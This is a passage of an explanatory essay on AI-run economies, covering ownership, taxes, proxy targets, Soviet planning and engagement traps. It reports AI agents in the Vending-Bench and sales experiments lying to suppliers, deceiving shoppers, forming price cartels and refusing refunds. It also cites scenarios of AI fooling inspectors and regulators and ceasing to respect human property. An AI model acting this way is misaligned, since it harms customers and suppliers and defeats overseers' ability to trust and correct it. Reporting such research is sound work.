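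Critics also argue that serving people costs too little to make a company fall behind its competitors. That depends on how people are paid. Suppose a company has $100 worth of machines, which grow by 20% a year if it reinvests everything. If it pays people $1 a year forever, it will end up only about 5% smaller than a rival that pays nothing. If it pays $10 a year, it will end up half as big. In both cases most of the damage happens early, because a fixed payment soon becomes trivial for a growing company. But if the company pays people a fixed share of its output, the gap keeps widening, as it did in the robot economy. Competition therefore seems compatible with people living well, but less so with their keeping the same share of the economy.

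A company that falls behind isn't necessarily in danger, because its owners can keep enjoying their wealth as long as others respect their property. Some critics therefore think that the serious risks are war, land grabs and a race to claim resources in space, and that treaties among the countries or groups involved are the best protection.

An AI manager can faithfully pursue its company's goal and still do harm if that goal is the wrong one. Companies generally try to raise their share price, but shareholders also breathe the air and drink the water, and an AI manager that was extremely good at raising the share price might pollute more. This is an ordinary externality, and governments already have remedies for it, including taxes, bans and lawsuits. These remedies will keep working as long as voters can get governments to use them.

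AI might make ownership more effective. Few small shareholders read company accounts, but an AI agent could read all of them and vote on its owner's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee AI labor closely, because it would be too fast, too large and too complex. AI overseers would solve the problem of speed, but people would still need a way to check the overseers. Much depends on how reliably AI managers stick to the goals they are given, which researchers have begun to test in experiments.

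### Who would own the machines

Shareholders could stay in charge of AI producers, but most people own few shares. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. If dividends replaced wages, production would still serve people, but mainly the few who own a lot of shares.

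Those few might not buy much. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, consider an AI industry whose owners already have nearly everything they want and reinvest almost all their returns. For everyone else, this would be much like an economy owned by the machines.

AI systems might also come to control assets themselves. Growiec and colleagues mention several ways this could happen. The law could make AI systems legal persons or let them sign contracts for their parent companies. The systems could also work through human front men or break the law. Some owners might hand over control voluntarily to gain market share.

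Companies could also end up with no human owners even if the status of AI did not change. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* suggests that firms that pay dividends to households would lose out to nonprofits and to firms owned by other firms. If two companies owned all of each other's shares, neither would owe anything to a person. Company law in many countries limits such arrangements, and companies without human investors have to fund their growth from their own earnings, while companies with human investors can sell new shares. The ability to sell shares matters most while automated firms are still small.

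In one version of Critch's story, automated organizations earn a digital currency, and one of them buys controlling shares in major real estate companies. By the end of the first year it is building 100,000 free homes a day, and many homeowners who might otherwise object to falling house prices receive free cars and yachts. People benefit greatly for a while, but these are gifts, and people have no right to demand that they continue.

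If AI systems owned a lot of capital but respected people's property, there would be what Growiec and colleagues call a dual economy, in which people keep their own machines and businesses while AI systems build up theirs. The human part could stay prosperous even as its share of the total fell toward zero. Sharma's result on spending and the human ownership share describes one way this could happen. The arrangement would become dangerous if both sides needed the same land, energy or minerals. Sufficiently powerful AI systems might then stop respecting human property, leaving people with whatever income the AI systems chose to give them.

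Inequality figures might not reveal that people are losing their share of the economy to AI systems. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, inequality among people could fall as this happened, because they would receive less income from capital and AI services, which is distributed much more unequally than wages. A country's population might look fairly equal in the statistics while its share of world output shrank every year. The human ownership share would reveal this decline much sooner.

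### Taxes and public funds

Governments could give everyone a claim on AI systems' output, but different taxes would work at different times. Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, wages have mostly disappeared but people still own and consume nearly everything. In the second, AI systems absorb a growing share of output for purposes that don't involve human consumption.

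For the first stage, they recommend taxing consumption. A permanent 25% tax on purchases takes a fifth of whatever people spend, whether the money came from wages, dividends or old savings. Because the rate is the same every year, people have no reason to save less. A yearly tax on factory robots would discourage firms from building them, so it is better to tax the services that robots sell to people, such as house cleaning. If the government pays out the revenue equally, the system helps people who own nothing.

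Korinek and Lockwood also favor taxing rents, which are returns above what is needed to get someone to produce something. Land is the classic source of rents, and an AI economy would add others, such as radio frequencies, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can recreate. In the example of the iron and the cars, all the income went to the owner of the iron. A tax on iron ownership could collect nearly all of that income without reducing the number of cars, as long as the supply of iron was fixed.

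A consumption tax fails in the second stage because it doesn't apply when one machine company buys from another, so it would raise nothing from the loop between the mine and the robot maker. Korinek and Lockwood therefore model an economy in which an AI entity owns all the capital and people live entirely on tax revenue. They compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree, since cutting more today leaves less to cut later.

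In the simplest version, the best yearly tax on the AI's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. If the AI's capital grows from $100 trillion to $120 trillion in a year, after the AI's spending on its own goals, a 4% tax gives people $4.8 trillion and leaves the capital about 15% larger than the year before. But if extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, they will want to consume more now. Under one common assumption about how quickly it matters less, the best tax is about 11%. This raises $12.7 trillion in the first year, but the capital then grows more slowly, so after about 14 years the tax raises less than the 4% tax would have.

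This calculation assumes that the AI entity pays the tax without hiding its capital, moving it abroad or lobbying for a lower rate, and that the tax doesn't change how much the entity spends on its own goals. A government that could tax such an entity every year would already have solved much of the problem of controlling it.

Giving people a stake in AI companies now is an alternative to taxing later. A public fund could buy shares in the companies and pay everyone a dividend. Under universal basic capital, each person would receive shares directly. Companies could also sign windfall clauses, voluntary promises to share exceptionally large profits. Korinek and Lockwood describe such schemes as a kind of insurance, because the schemes pay little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if it replaces most human work.

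| Policy | While people own the economy | If AI systems own most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on consumption | Reaches all household spending | Misses trade between machines |
| Tax on land and other rents | Raises money without reducing output | Still works if the government can collect it |
| Tax on machines and other capital | Discourages investment | Becomes the main source of revenue |
| Public fund or universal basic capital | Gives everyone a share of profits | Covers only the shares people still hold |

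Growiec and colleagues are less enthusiastic about consumption taxes and prefer universal basic capital. In their comparison, a consumption tax that pays for a basic income reduces inequality less reliably than a tax on capital does, because it falls on everyone's spending instead of on the most unequal incomes. The disagreement arises partly because Korinek and Lockwood look for the tax that does the least damage to production and saving, while Growiec and colleagues focus on inequality and deliberately leave most of people's reactions out of their model.

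A basic income financed by a capital tax could give people the same money as universal basic capital, but it would be easier to erode. A small group would still own the machines and have an incentive to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits, whereas shares grow with the economy automatically. Growiec and colleagues, like Imas, would not let people sell their shares, because otherwise the rich could soon own them again. Both policies would work better with international agreement, since capital can move to countries that don't take part.

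Growiec and colleagues also find that taxing AI software, for example by charging for each word or image it generates, would eventually raise little money. Software is easy to copy, so once it can do all the work, the chips and robots it runs on would be the scarce resources, and their owners would receive the income instead.

Governments have made changes this large before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the possible changes with the creation of the welfare state in the late 19th century, modern income taxes in the early 20th and value added taxes after that. Governments made each change in response to a major shift in the economy, though sometimes late. But those governments depended on their citizens' work and taxes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, waiting would be riskier this time, because people would be asking for a share of the machines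 after the government had stopped needing their work and taxes.

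## What happens when managers, human or AI, pursue a production or profit target

The owners of the machines still have to tell managers what to aim for. An instruction like "do whatever is best for people" is hard to check, so owners and governments usually pick something they can count, such as tonnes of steel, units sold or profit. A proxy target is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of what they actually care about.

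### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them to control the economy. Goodhart's law is better known in a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is too strong as a general rule, since a courier who earns $2 for each parcel mostly just delivers parcels.

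In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out when a target does harm. Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are easier to measure than others. If the tasks compete for a worker's time, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

Suppose the manager of a robot factory divides a 40-hour week between building robots and testing them. An hour of building produces one robot, and the robots last one year for every ten hours of weekly testing. On a flat salary, she splits her time evenly. The owner can count robots but can't tell how long they will last, so he offers her a bonus for each robot. The less she tests, the more it bothers her to cut further, so every $10 of bonus moves only five hours from testing to building.

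| Bonus per robot | Robots built per week | Years each robot lasts | Total years of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| $10 | 25 | 1.5 | 37.5 |
| $20 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| $30 | 35 | 0.5 | 17.5 |

The largest bonus raises output by 75% and cuts the service customers get by more than half. The smallest raises output by 25% and cuts service by only about 6%. Rewarding a flawed measure may therefore do little harm if the reward is weak, but can be disastrous if it is strong. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when nobody can measure an essential task, a flat salary can be the best contract. This is one argument against paying teachers by their students' test scores.

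The manager's reluctance to skip testing limits the damage. If she didn't mind how she spent her time, even a dollar of bonus would lead her to spend all 40 hours on production and none on testing, and the factory would make 40 robots a week that broke immediately. An AI manager might behave like that if its only goal were the number in its instructions.

### The Soviet plan

The Soviet Union ran a large economy on output targets for about six decades. Gosplan, the state planning committee, set goals for major products, and ministries divided them among factories. A factory's plan had many parts, but gross output, measured in rubles or in physical units such as tonnes, usually mattered most. Managers earned a bonus for meeting the plan and lost it if they fell even slightly short. If they beat the plan by a lot, planners raised the next one, so managers hid how much their factories could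 produce.

Targets for gross output in rubles rewarded waste, because gross output includes the value of materials. A clothing factory that made a coat from 60 rubles' worth of cloth instead of 30 got credit for 30 more rubles of output without any extra sewing.

Targets in physical units caused other problems, and the economist Alec Nove collected many examples from the Soviet press. Factories with targets in tonnes made steel sheet too thick, and trucking firms with targets in tonne-kilometers sent trucks on needless journeys. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could, because planners measured their output in tonnes.

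The most famous example is a cartoon from the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, described by Nove, in which a factory meets its monthly target with a single gigantic nail. There is no good evidence that any factory did this, though people often retell it as fact.

Researchers later found real cases in Soviet records that are nearly as strange. In 1959 Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of the Ryazan region, promised to triple its meat deliveries to the state within a year. Local officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, bought meat from other regions and announced that they had succeeded. The next year deliveries collapsed, and Larionov killed himself.

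The marine biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham found that Soviet fleets killed nearly 180,000 more whales than the Soviet Union reported, although the country had little use for much of the catch. Crews earned bonuses for beating their targets, and a good year raised the next year's target. Other managers reported goods that didn't exist, as the historian Mark Harrison found in party investigators' files from 1943 to 1962.

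Abram Bergson, the leading American expert on Soviet national income, estimated that household consumption fell from about 80% of Soviet output in 1928 to a little over half in 1937. The main reason was that Stalin's government wanted steel and weapons more than consumer goods such as shoes, and it would have pursued the same priorities even with perfect measures of output. Flawed targets do help explain why factories made so many shoes that nobody wanted.

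Even so, consumption per person more than doubled between 1950 and 1980, by Western estimates, though in 1976 it was only about a third of the American level.

### Reforms, and why the system lasted

Soviet leaders kept trying to fix these problems. In 1964 they let two clothing firms, Bolshevichka in Moscow and Mayak in Gorky, produce what shops ordered instead of aiming at a gross output target. The next year Premier Alexei Kosygin made sales and profit the main targets for much of industry.

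This helped less than the reformers had hoped. The state still set prices, so a factory could earn a high profit only because officials had priced its goods too high. Many goods were so scarce that people bought whatever they could find, which made sales a poor guide to what they preferred. Ministries also kept ordering factories to produce particular quantities. In 1979 the state switched to a form of net output to stop rewarding factories for using expensive materials. The economist Gertrude Schroeder called this series of reforms a "treadmill."

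An economy that served consumers this badly could last for decades partly because the state covered factories' losses, so they didn't go bankrupt. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. It meant that factory managers needed their ministry's approval more than satisfied customers. Families made up for some of the shortages by growing food on private plots and trading informally, and from the 1970s oil exports helped pay for imported grain.

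Repression made complaining dangerous, but Soviet leaders couldn't ignore consumers altogether. In 1962 troops killed more than twenty people in Novocherkassk during a protest that began over food prices and wages. For decades afterward, the government avoided raising the official prices of basic foods. It needed people to keep coming to work, whereas a government with a fully automated economy wouldn't.

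The armed forces got better goods than families did. Their inspectors worked inside the factories and could reject anything that wasn't good enough, while a family that turned down a badly made coat might not find another.

### AI agents that write sales pitches

In a competitive market, ordinary customers can also refuse to buy. A firm can't meet a profit target by making heavy chandeliers unless people buy them, but it can mislead people into doing so.

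In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training an AI model to sell also makes it more deceptive. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write pitches for electronics based on real Amazon product descriptions. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and 20 simulated shoppers, all played by another AI model, chose between them. They then trained each model on its winning pitches. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the shoppers' comments. They compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new products.

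Llama's trained pitches beat its untrained ones about 56% of the time. Real people preferred the trained pitches at almost the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product also rose, despite instructions to be truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description.

El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is small in absolute terms, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about one more misleading pitch in 300. Qwen's rate rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%, but its sales barely changed, so the extra deception can't have increased them much. El and Zou also trained the models to win votes and social media engagement, and found more harmful content in most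 cases, though Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

The shoppers in this experiment never received the product, so they couldn't return it, warn anyone or shop elsewhere next time. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that training on sales alone can encourage some deception, but weak evidence of how much would persist in a market with repeat customers.

### AI agents that run shops

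In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office, selling real goods to real customers. Anthropic instructed Claudius to make a profit by stocking popular products. Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

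For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. One aim was to stop Claudius from giving discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, and giveaways halved. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item instead of part of it. The shop started making money, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Cash. Requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price seems to have helped more.

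Anthropic blamed many of the shop's problems on the models' training to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. This resembles the robot manager's reluctance to skip testing, and it benefited customers for a time. Futurism reported that when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* journalists try the system, it started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish before going broke.

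Newer models are much better at making money. Andon Labs, the company that helped Anthropic run the shop, also built a simulated vending machine business. The original version, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), tested whether AI agents could stay on track over long periods, and found that their performance often got worse over time. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs the business for one simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and handling complaints. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end.

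The table shows average balances from solo runs and conduct described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of the conduct occurred in a competitive version in which several agents run machines at the same location.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
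| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

Some of the lies worked. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda. It asked for $1.00 and the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

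But the most profitable model was also one that never lied, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty. Behavior also hasn't consistently worsened as models improved. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 as better behaved than earlier versions and Claude Fable 5 as a step back. Cartels don't always last, either. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. It acted in bad faith, but customers benefited from the lower price.

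The simulation probably makes bad conduct look more profitable than it would be in a real shop. Andon Labs lists factors that affect sales, such as the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price, but not the shop's reputation, so a model that refuses refunds may lose no customers. There were also only about half a dozen runs for each model.

Several groups published similar tests in 2026, covering online stores and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that such tests mainly score a business by its cumulative economic results. AI developers also have a multitask problem. Software can easily score a bank balance, but someone has to read thousands of messages to learn how the agent treated its suppliers. A company that trained models on the balance alone would reward them for any lie that increased it.

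Losing money can also change what agents do. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. The pressure to recover losses affected which tools the agents chose, and the researchers had made some harmful ways to recover available, such as dealing on the dark web.

AI agents have found real customers harder to win than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began reporting results in December 2026, agents think up businesses and try to run them at a profit in the real world. The first 15 businesses, which include a same-day printer of funeral programs, had together made 12 sales and lost about $2,700, and ten had sold nothing. Andon Labs also has an AI-run store in San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarizes one visitor's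 report in its headline as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast."

### When AI agents do the shopping

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. Nobody can list every situation in advance, so the agent may optimize something its owner didn't intend. For example, an AI shopper with an incomplete picture of its owner's tastes will sometimes buy the wrong thing. If people let AI agents shop for them, sellers will have to meet the agents' criteria instead of the buyers'.

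Prices still reflect what people want if each shopper buys only a small share of the total and these mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. But if millions of shoppers run the same model and share its biases, the mistakes add up, and firms will make what the model is biased toward.

Microsoft researchers found a bias like this in 2025 in Magentic Marketplace, a simulation in which AI agents bought services from other AI agents. With good search results, the best models came close to finding the best deals for their customers. But all of them strongly favored the first offer they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous for sellers as offering better quality. Sellers in such a market would spend money on answering faster, even though no customer wanted it. Newer models may have less of this bias, but sellers would still gain from finding whatever biases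 remain.

Prices could also stop reflecting costs. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from German gas stations that this happens in real markets.

### Orders and customers

The Soviet chandelier factory got credit for whatever it made, whereas the AI businesses on Make Me a Million-Bench get nothing until somebody pays them, and so far hardly anybody has. This makes profit a much better proxy target than tonnage where customers have money, know what they are buying and can go elsewhere. An AI-run firm with honest accounts and well-informed customers has little reason to repeat the Soviet mistakes.

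Profit is a worse target when customers can't judge what they are getting. A firm can then earn more by misleading customers than by serving them well, so deception and poor information cause much of the harm that badly chosen units caused in Soviet plans. AI could make this worse by writing a different misleading pitch for every customer. Buyers can protect themselves if they know how a seller has behaved before. Hadfield and Koh discuss keeping records of AI agents' past conduct for this purpose, though such records don't help much if an agent can falsify them.

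Even in a market economy, managers set targets by decree inside their firms. The American bank Wells Fargo pushed its staff to sell each household eight products. In 2016 regulators fined it $185 million because employees had opened as many as two million accounts that customers might not have authorized. Customers could leave the bank in response, but only if they noticed the accounts.

AI might bring more of the economy under such internal targets. Hadfield and Koh point out that many limits on firms' growth are human, such as slow communication and a dislike of work. AI agents can share information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them not to shirk. If a few enormous firms made most of their own inputs, prices and customers would guide only the last step of production, and the earlier steps would depend on how well the firms set their targets.

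### Will easily measured goals win out?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, argued in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that AI would make proxy targets much more dangerous. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, which a company can use to quickly find which advertisement sells the most. Whether its customers will be better off in ten years can't be learned that way, so the company has to think about it carefully. Christiano therefore expected AI to improve advertising much faster than it improved anyone's understanding of customers' lives.

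In his scenario, people notice some of the damage and respond with new rules and better measures. AI systems then learn to satisfy those too, until people can no longer tell what has gone wrong. Companies become more profitable, but increasingly by manipulating customers and regulators. Even investors who want to do good with their profits are surrounded by advisers skilled at making them feel they have.

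The experiments support the beginning of this story more than the end. AI agents have become much better at raising a bank balance. Grok 4.3 finished its year on Vending-Bench with $35, and Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537. Some of the better agents also lie, but the lies Andon Labs describes are simple. Its staff could catch them by comparing an email with the model's own records, though a supplier who receives the email can't make that comparison.

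The main reply to Christiano is that more capable AI can also measure more of what people value. It could interview every customer a year after a purchase, or predict how long a product will last. Suppose an AI inspector in the robot factory can confirm how many hours the manager spends on testing, and the owner pays her $20 for each of those hours on top of the $30 bonus per robot. She then builds for 25 hours and tests for 15, and customers get 37.5 years of service instead of 17.5. This recovers most of the lost service, although the new measure is still imperfect.

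This reply is right about what AI could do, but the inspector's report is itself a proxy target, and a factory with an equally capable AI might learn to fool the inspector. The owner also needs a reason to pay for testing. A company could know exactly which robots would serve people best and still sell flimsy ones if those were more profitable. Better measurement therefore helps customers more when they control it. If a customer's AI agent tracks which robots broke early and stops buying from the factory that made them, the owner loses money by skipping the tests.

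## The difference between what people buy and what they want

An AI agent that remembers which robots broke can protect its owner from dishonest sellers. But people who know exactly what they are buying can still end up with things that do them little good. They may buy on impulse, or because everyone else has, so what they buy can differ from what they say they prefer or would choose on reflection.

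### Wants that production creates

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, that a rich society can't justify more production by pointing to people's wants. His argument has three steps:

1. More production is worth having because it satisfies wants.
2. As a society gets richer, production itself creates more and more of the wants it satisfies. Advertising does this deliberately, and so does the sight of a neighbor's new car.
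3. If production creates a want, satisfying that want is no reason to produce.

Galbraith compared people who praise production that creates the wants it satisfies to someone applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel is turning. He thought that any want an advertisement can create isn't very urgent, since a hungry man doesn't need an advertisement to make him want food. He concluded only that welfare might be no higher at a higher level of production, because people would have more goods but also more wants.

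Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that the third step doesn't follow. People are born wanting little more than food, shelter and sex, and they learn to want almost everything else from others. For example, people didn't want novels until someone had written one. By Galbraith's reasoning, literature would be worthless, and so would the work of teachers who give children a taste for it.

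Hayek also thought Galbraith had exaggerated the second step. Each producer tries to influence customers, but so do its competitors, and customers also learn from one another, so no producer can decide what a particular person will want. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could do this.

AI might bring such control closer. Competition among persuaders protects people less if they hear about most products from a single AI assistant that knows what has persuaded them before. There is little sign of this control yet. In El and Zou's experiment, training models to sell made their pitches at most modestly more persuasive.

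Suppose an AI sales agent persuades Ben, who has never thought about playing music, to buy a piano. A year later he plays every evening and is glad he bought it. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* quotes Jobs defending this kind of selling: "people don't know what they want until you show it to them." Another agent then persuades Ben that his teeth look yellow. He worries about them until he buys a whitening kit, and is glad he bought that too.

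| Ben's satisfaction | Before the sales pitch | After the pitch, without the product | With the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Whitening kit | 50 | 40 | 50 |

Once Ben has heard the sales pitches, each product raises his satisfaction by 10, so he might pay the same for either and get the same consumer surplus. But the whitening kit only undoes the harm done by its own pitch. Although a seller created both wants, Galbraith is right about the kit and Hayek is right about the piano, because only the piano leaves Ben better off than he would be if the product had never existed.

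Ben's gladness isn't conclusive, because an agent that can make him want something can also keep telling him he chose wisely. His gladness is better evidence if it lasts after the messages stop and after he learns how the agent persuaded him.

### Watching more than you want to

People can also consume too much of something they like. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absentmindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

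In their model, a person watches a series of videos. If a video appeals to her impulses, which happens with probability *p*, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise she decides deliberately whether to stay. A video is worth *v* to her while she is still interested, and the time it takes is worth *W* to her elsewhere. After each video there is a probability *q* that she is still interested. Her expected benefit from a visit is

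(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first part is what she gains while she is interested, and the second is what she loses by watching after that.

Suppose a video is worth 15 cents to Ann, her time is worth 10 cents, and *q* is 90%, so she wants to watch ten videos on average.

| Chance that impulse carries her on | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 50 cents |
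| 50% | 11 | 40 cents |
| 75% | 13 | 20 cents |
| 83% | 15 | 0 cents |
| 90% | 0 | 0 cents |

Ann knows her own habits, so in the last row she stays away. A company that picks videos to make her visits as long as possible will stop at 83%, where she watches 50% more than she wants to and gets no benefit. The company might mean well, but if it sees her visits grow from ten videos to thirteen, it can't tell whether the videos have become better or only harder to stop watching.

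Videos that are hard to stop watching can also be better videos. Suppose their value to Ann rises steadily from 15 cents to 19 as *p* goes from 0 to 100%. Her benefit then peaks at 60 cents when *p* is 50%. The longest visits, of almost 19 videos, again give her no benefit.

A real company would probably leave its customers with some benefit, because people have different limits, and pushing Ann to hers would drive others away. The model also assumes that Ann's deliberate judgment is what she really wants. That assumption about welfare seems reasonable for videos, but her behavior can't prove it.

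In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what people respond to with what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of posts for each. One set was the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user. The algorithm chose posts by predicting whether the user would reply, share, linger and so on. The other set was the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

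Overall, participants liked the algorithm's posts very slightly more than posts from accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political posts were also much angrier. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for politics at least, more use didn't mean people were seeing what they said they wanted. The differences in how much participants liked the posts were small, and participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

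Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's roughly 20 posts by what that person said they wanted to see. This produced a happier and less hostile selection, but mostly by removing posts from the other political side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want can therefore have bad effects too.

### Products that people would pay to get rid of

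Ann could solve her problem by deleting the app, but for many students that would make things worse. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students.

They first asked how much money each student would need to give up the app for four weeks while everybody else kept it, and then how much the student would need if the other participants at the same university had also received offers to quit. Finally, they asked what each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants to quit, including the student. The researchers would later carry out some of these offers, so students had a reason to answer honestly. They said they would have all participants at a university quit if they could recruit two thirds of its students.

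The table shows averages for people who used each app. The figures come from *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others have offers to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

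The average TikTok user would pay $24 for her campus to be without TikTok, so she is $24 worse off than if nobody there had it. Quitting alone would leave her another $55 worse off, or $79 in total. She therefore keeps using it, and the usual measure of consumer surplus counts a $55 benefit. As with Ben's whitening kit, the product looks valuable because its existence has made life without it worse.

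Users who wanted a shutdown most often said they still used the app because they feared missing out. Most participants who didn't use the apps would also pay for a shutdown, including 83% of those who didn't use TikTok.

The students who took part may have been unusually unhappy with social media. According to the 2024 version of the paper, only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study. Students also put the chance that the Instagram shutdown would happen at only about 45%, but those who thought it more likely valued the app even less, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the result. Students don't seem to dislike phone apps in general, since only 5% wanted a world without map apps.

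A company can profit from such a trap by making life harder for people who don't buy. Bursztyn and colleagues point to the iPhone, which displays texts from Android phones in green bubbles, so that teenagers without iPhones stand out. An AI manager that tried thousands of product designs and kept whatever sold best could find features like this even if nobody intended to exclude anyone.

If one app closed, some of its users would probably end up in a similar trap on another. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025) that people valued other social apps much more when everyone left TikTok together than when one person left alone.

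### Goods that only some people can have

A positional good is one whose value depends on having more or better than other people. If 1,000 applicants compete for 100 university places and each family raises its spending on tutoring from $1,000 to $5,000, tutors earn another $4 million but the university still admits 100 students. The students may learn something, but the families' extra spending cancels out in the competition for places.

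A 1998 survey at the Harvard School of Public Health asked people to choose between two worlds. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half chose the lower income.

Some people who buy status goods would prefer that those goods didn't exist. In surveys from a 2023 draft of the collective traps paper, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex for themselves preferred a world without them, as did 69% of people who didn't own any. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year. Unlike the students, these people had no money at stake, and iPhone owners may want fewer releases for reasons unrelated to status.

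Hayek thought critics exaggerated the importance of status. He recalled Europeans who went short of food to keep up a respectable appearance, and argued that this didn't show they had more income than they could use well. They still needed the food. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks people competing for status have all they need, but it also means the competition can leave real needs unmet.

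Automation can make good copies of almost any object cheaper, but it can't give everyone the best view in town. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in 1976 that as societies get richer, people compete more for things that growth can't supply. An automated economy could make this competition much more intense, with families spending little on food and clothes and most of their money trying to outbid one another for these things. Competition for status may also be one reason people work long hours.

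### Does more income make people happier?

If positional goods matter a great deal, economic growth might do little for well-being. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans on average had not become happier as the country grew richer. He argued that this was because people judge their incomes by comparing them with other people's.

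In 2008, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers used data from many more countries to challenge Richard Easterlin's claim that long-run economic growth does not make people happier. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, by about as much as the link between income and satisfaction within countries would predict, and that well-being had generally risen with growth, though not in the United States. Easterlin replied that happiness and income rise and fall together in booms and recessions but not over ten years or more.

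He and his colleagues later found that life satisfaction in China did not rise between 1990 and 2010, although consumption per person increased at least fourfold. They blamed unemployment and the loss of secure jobs and benefits as state companies laid off workers. If they are right, people can become much richer and still lose something they value more. The same could happen in an economy that automates quickly.

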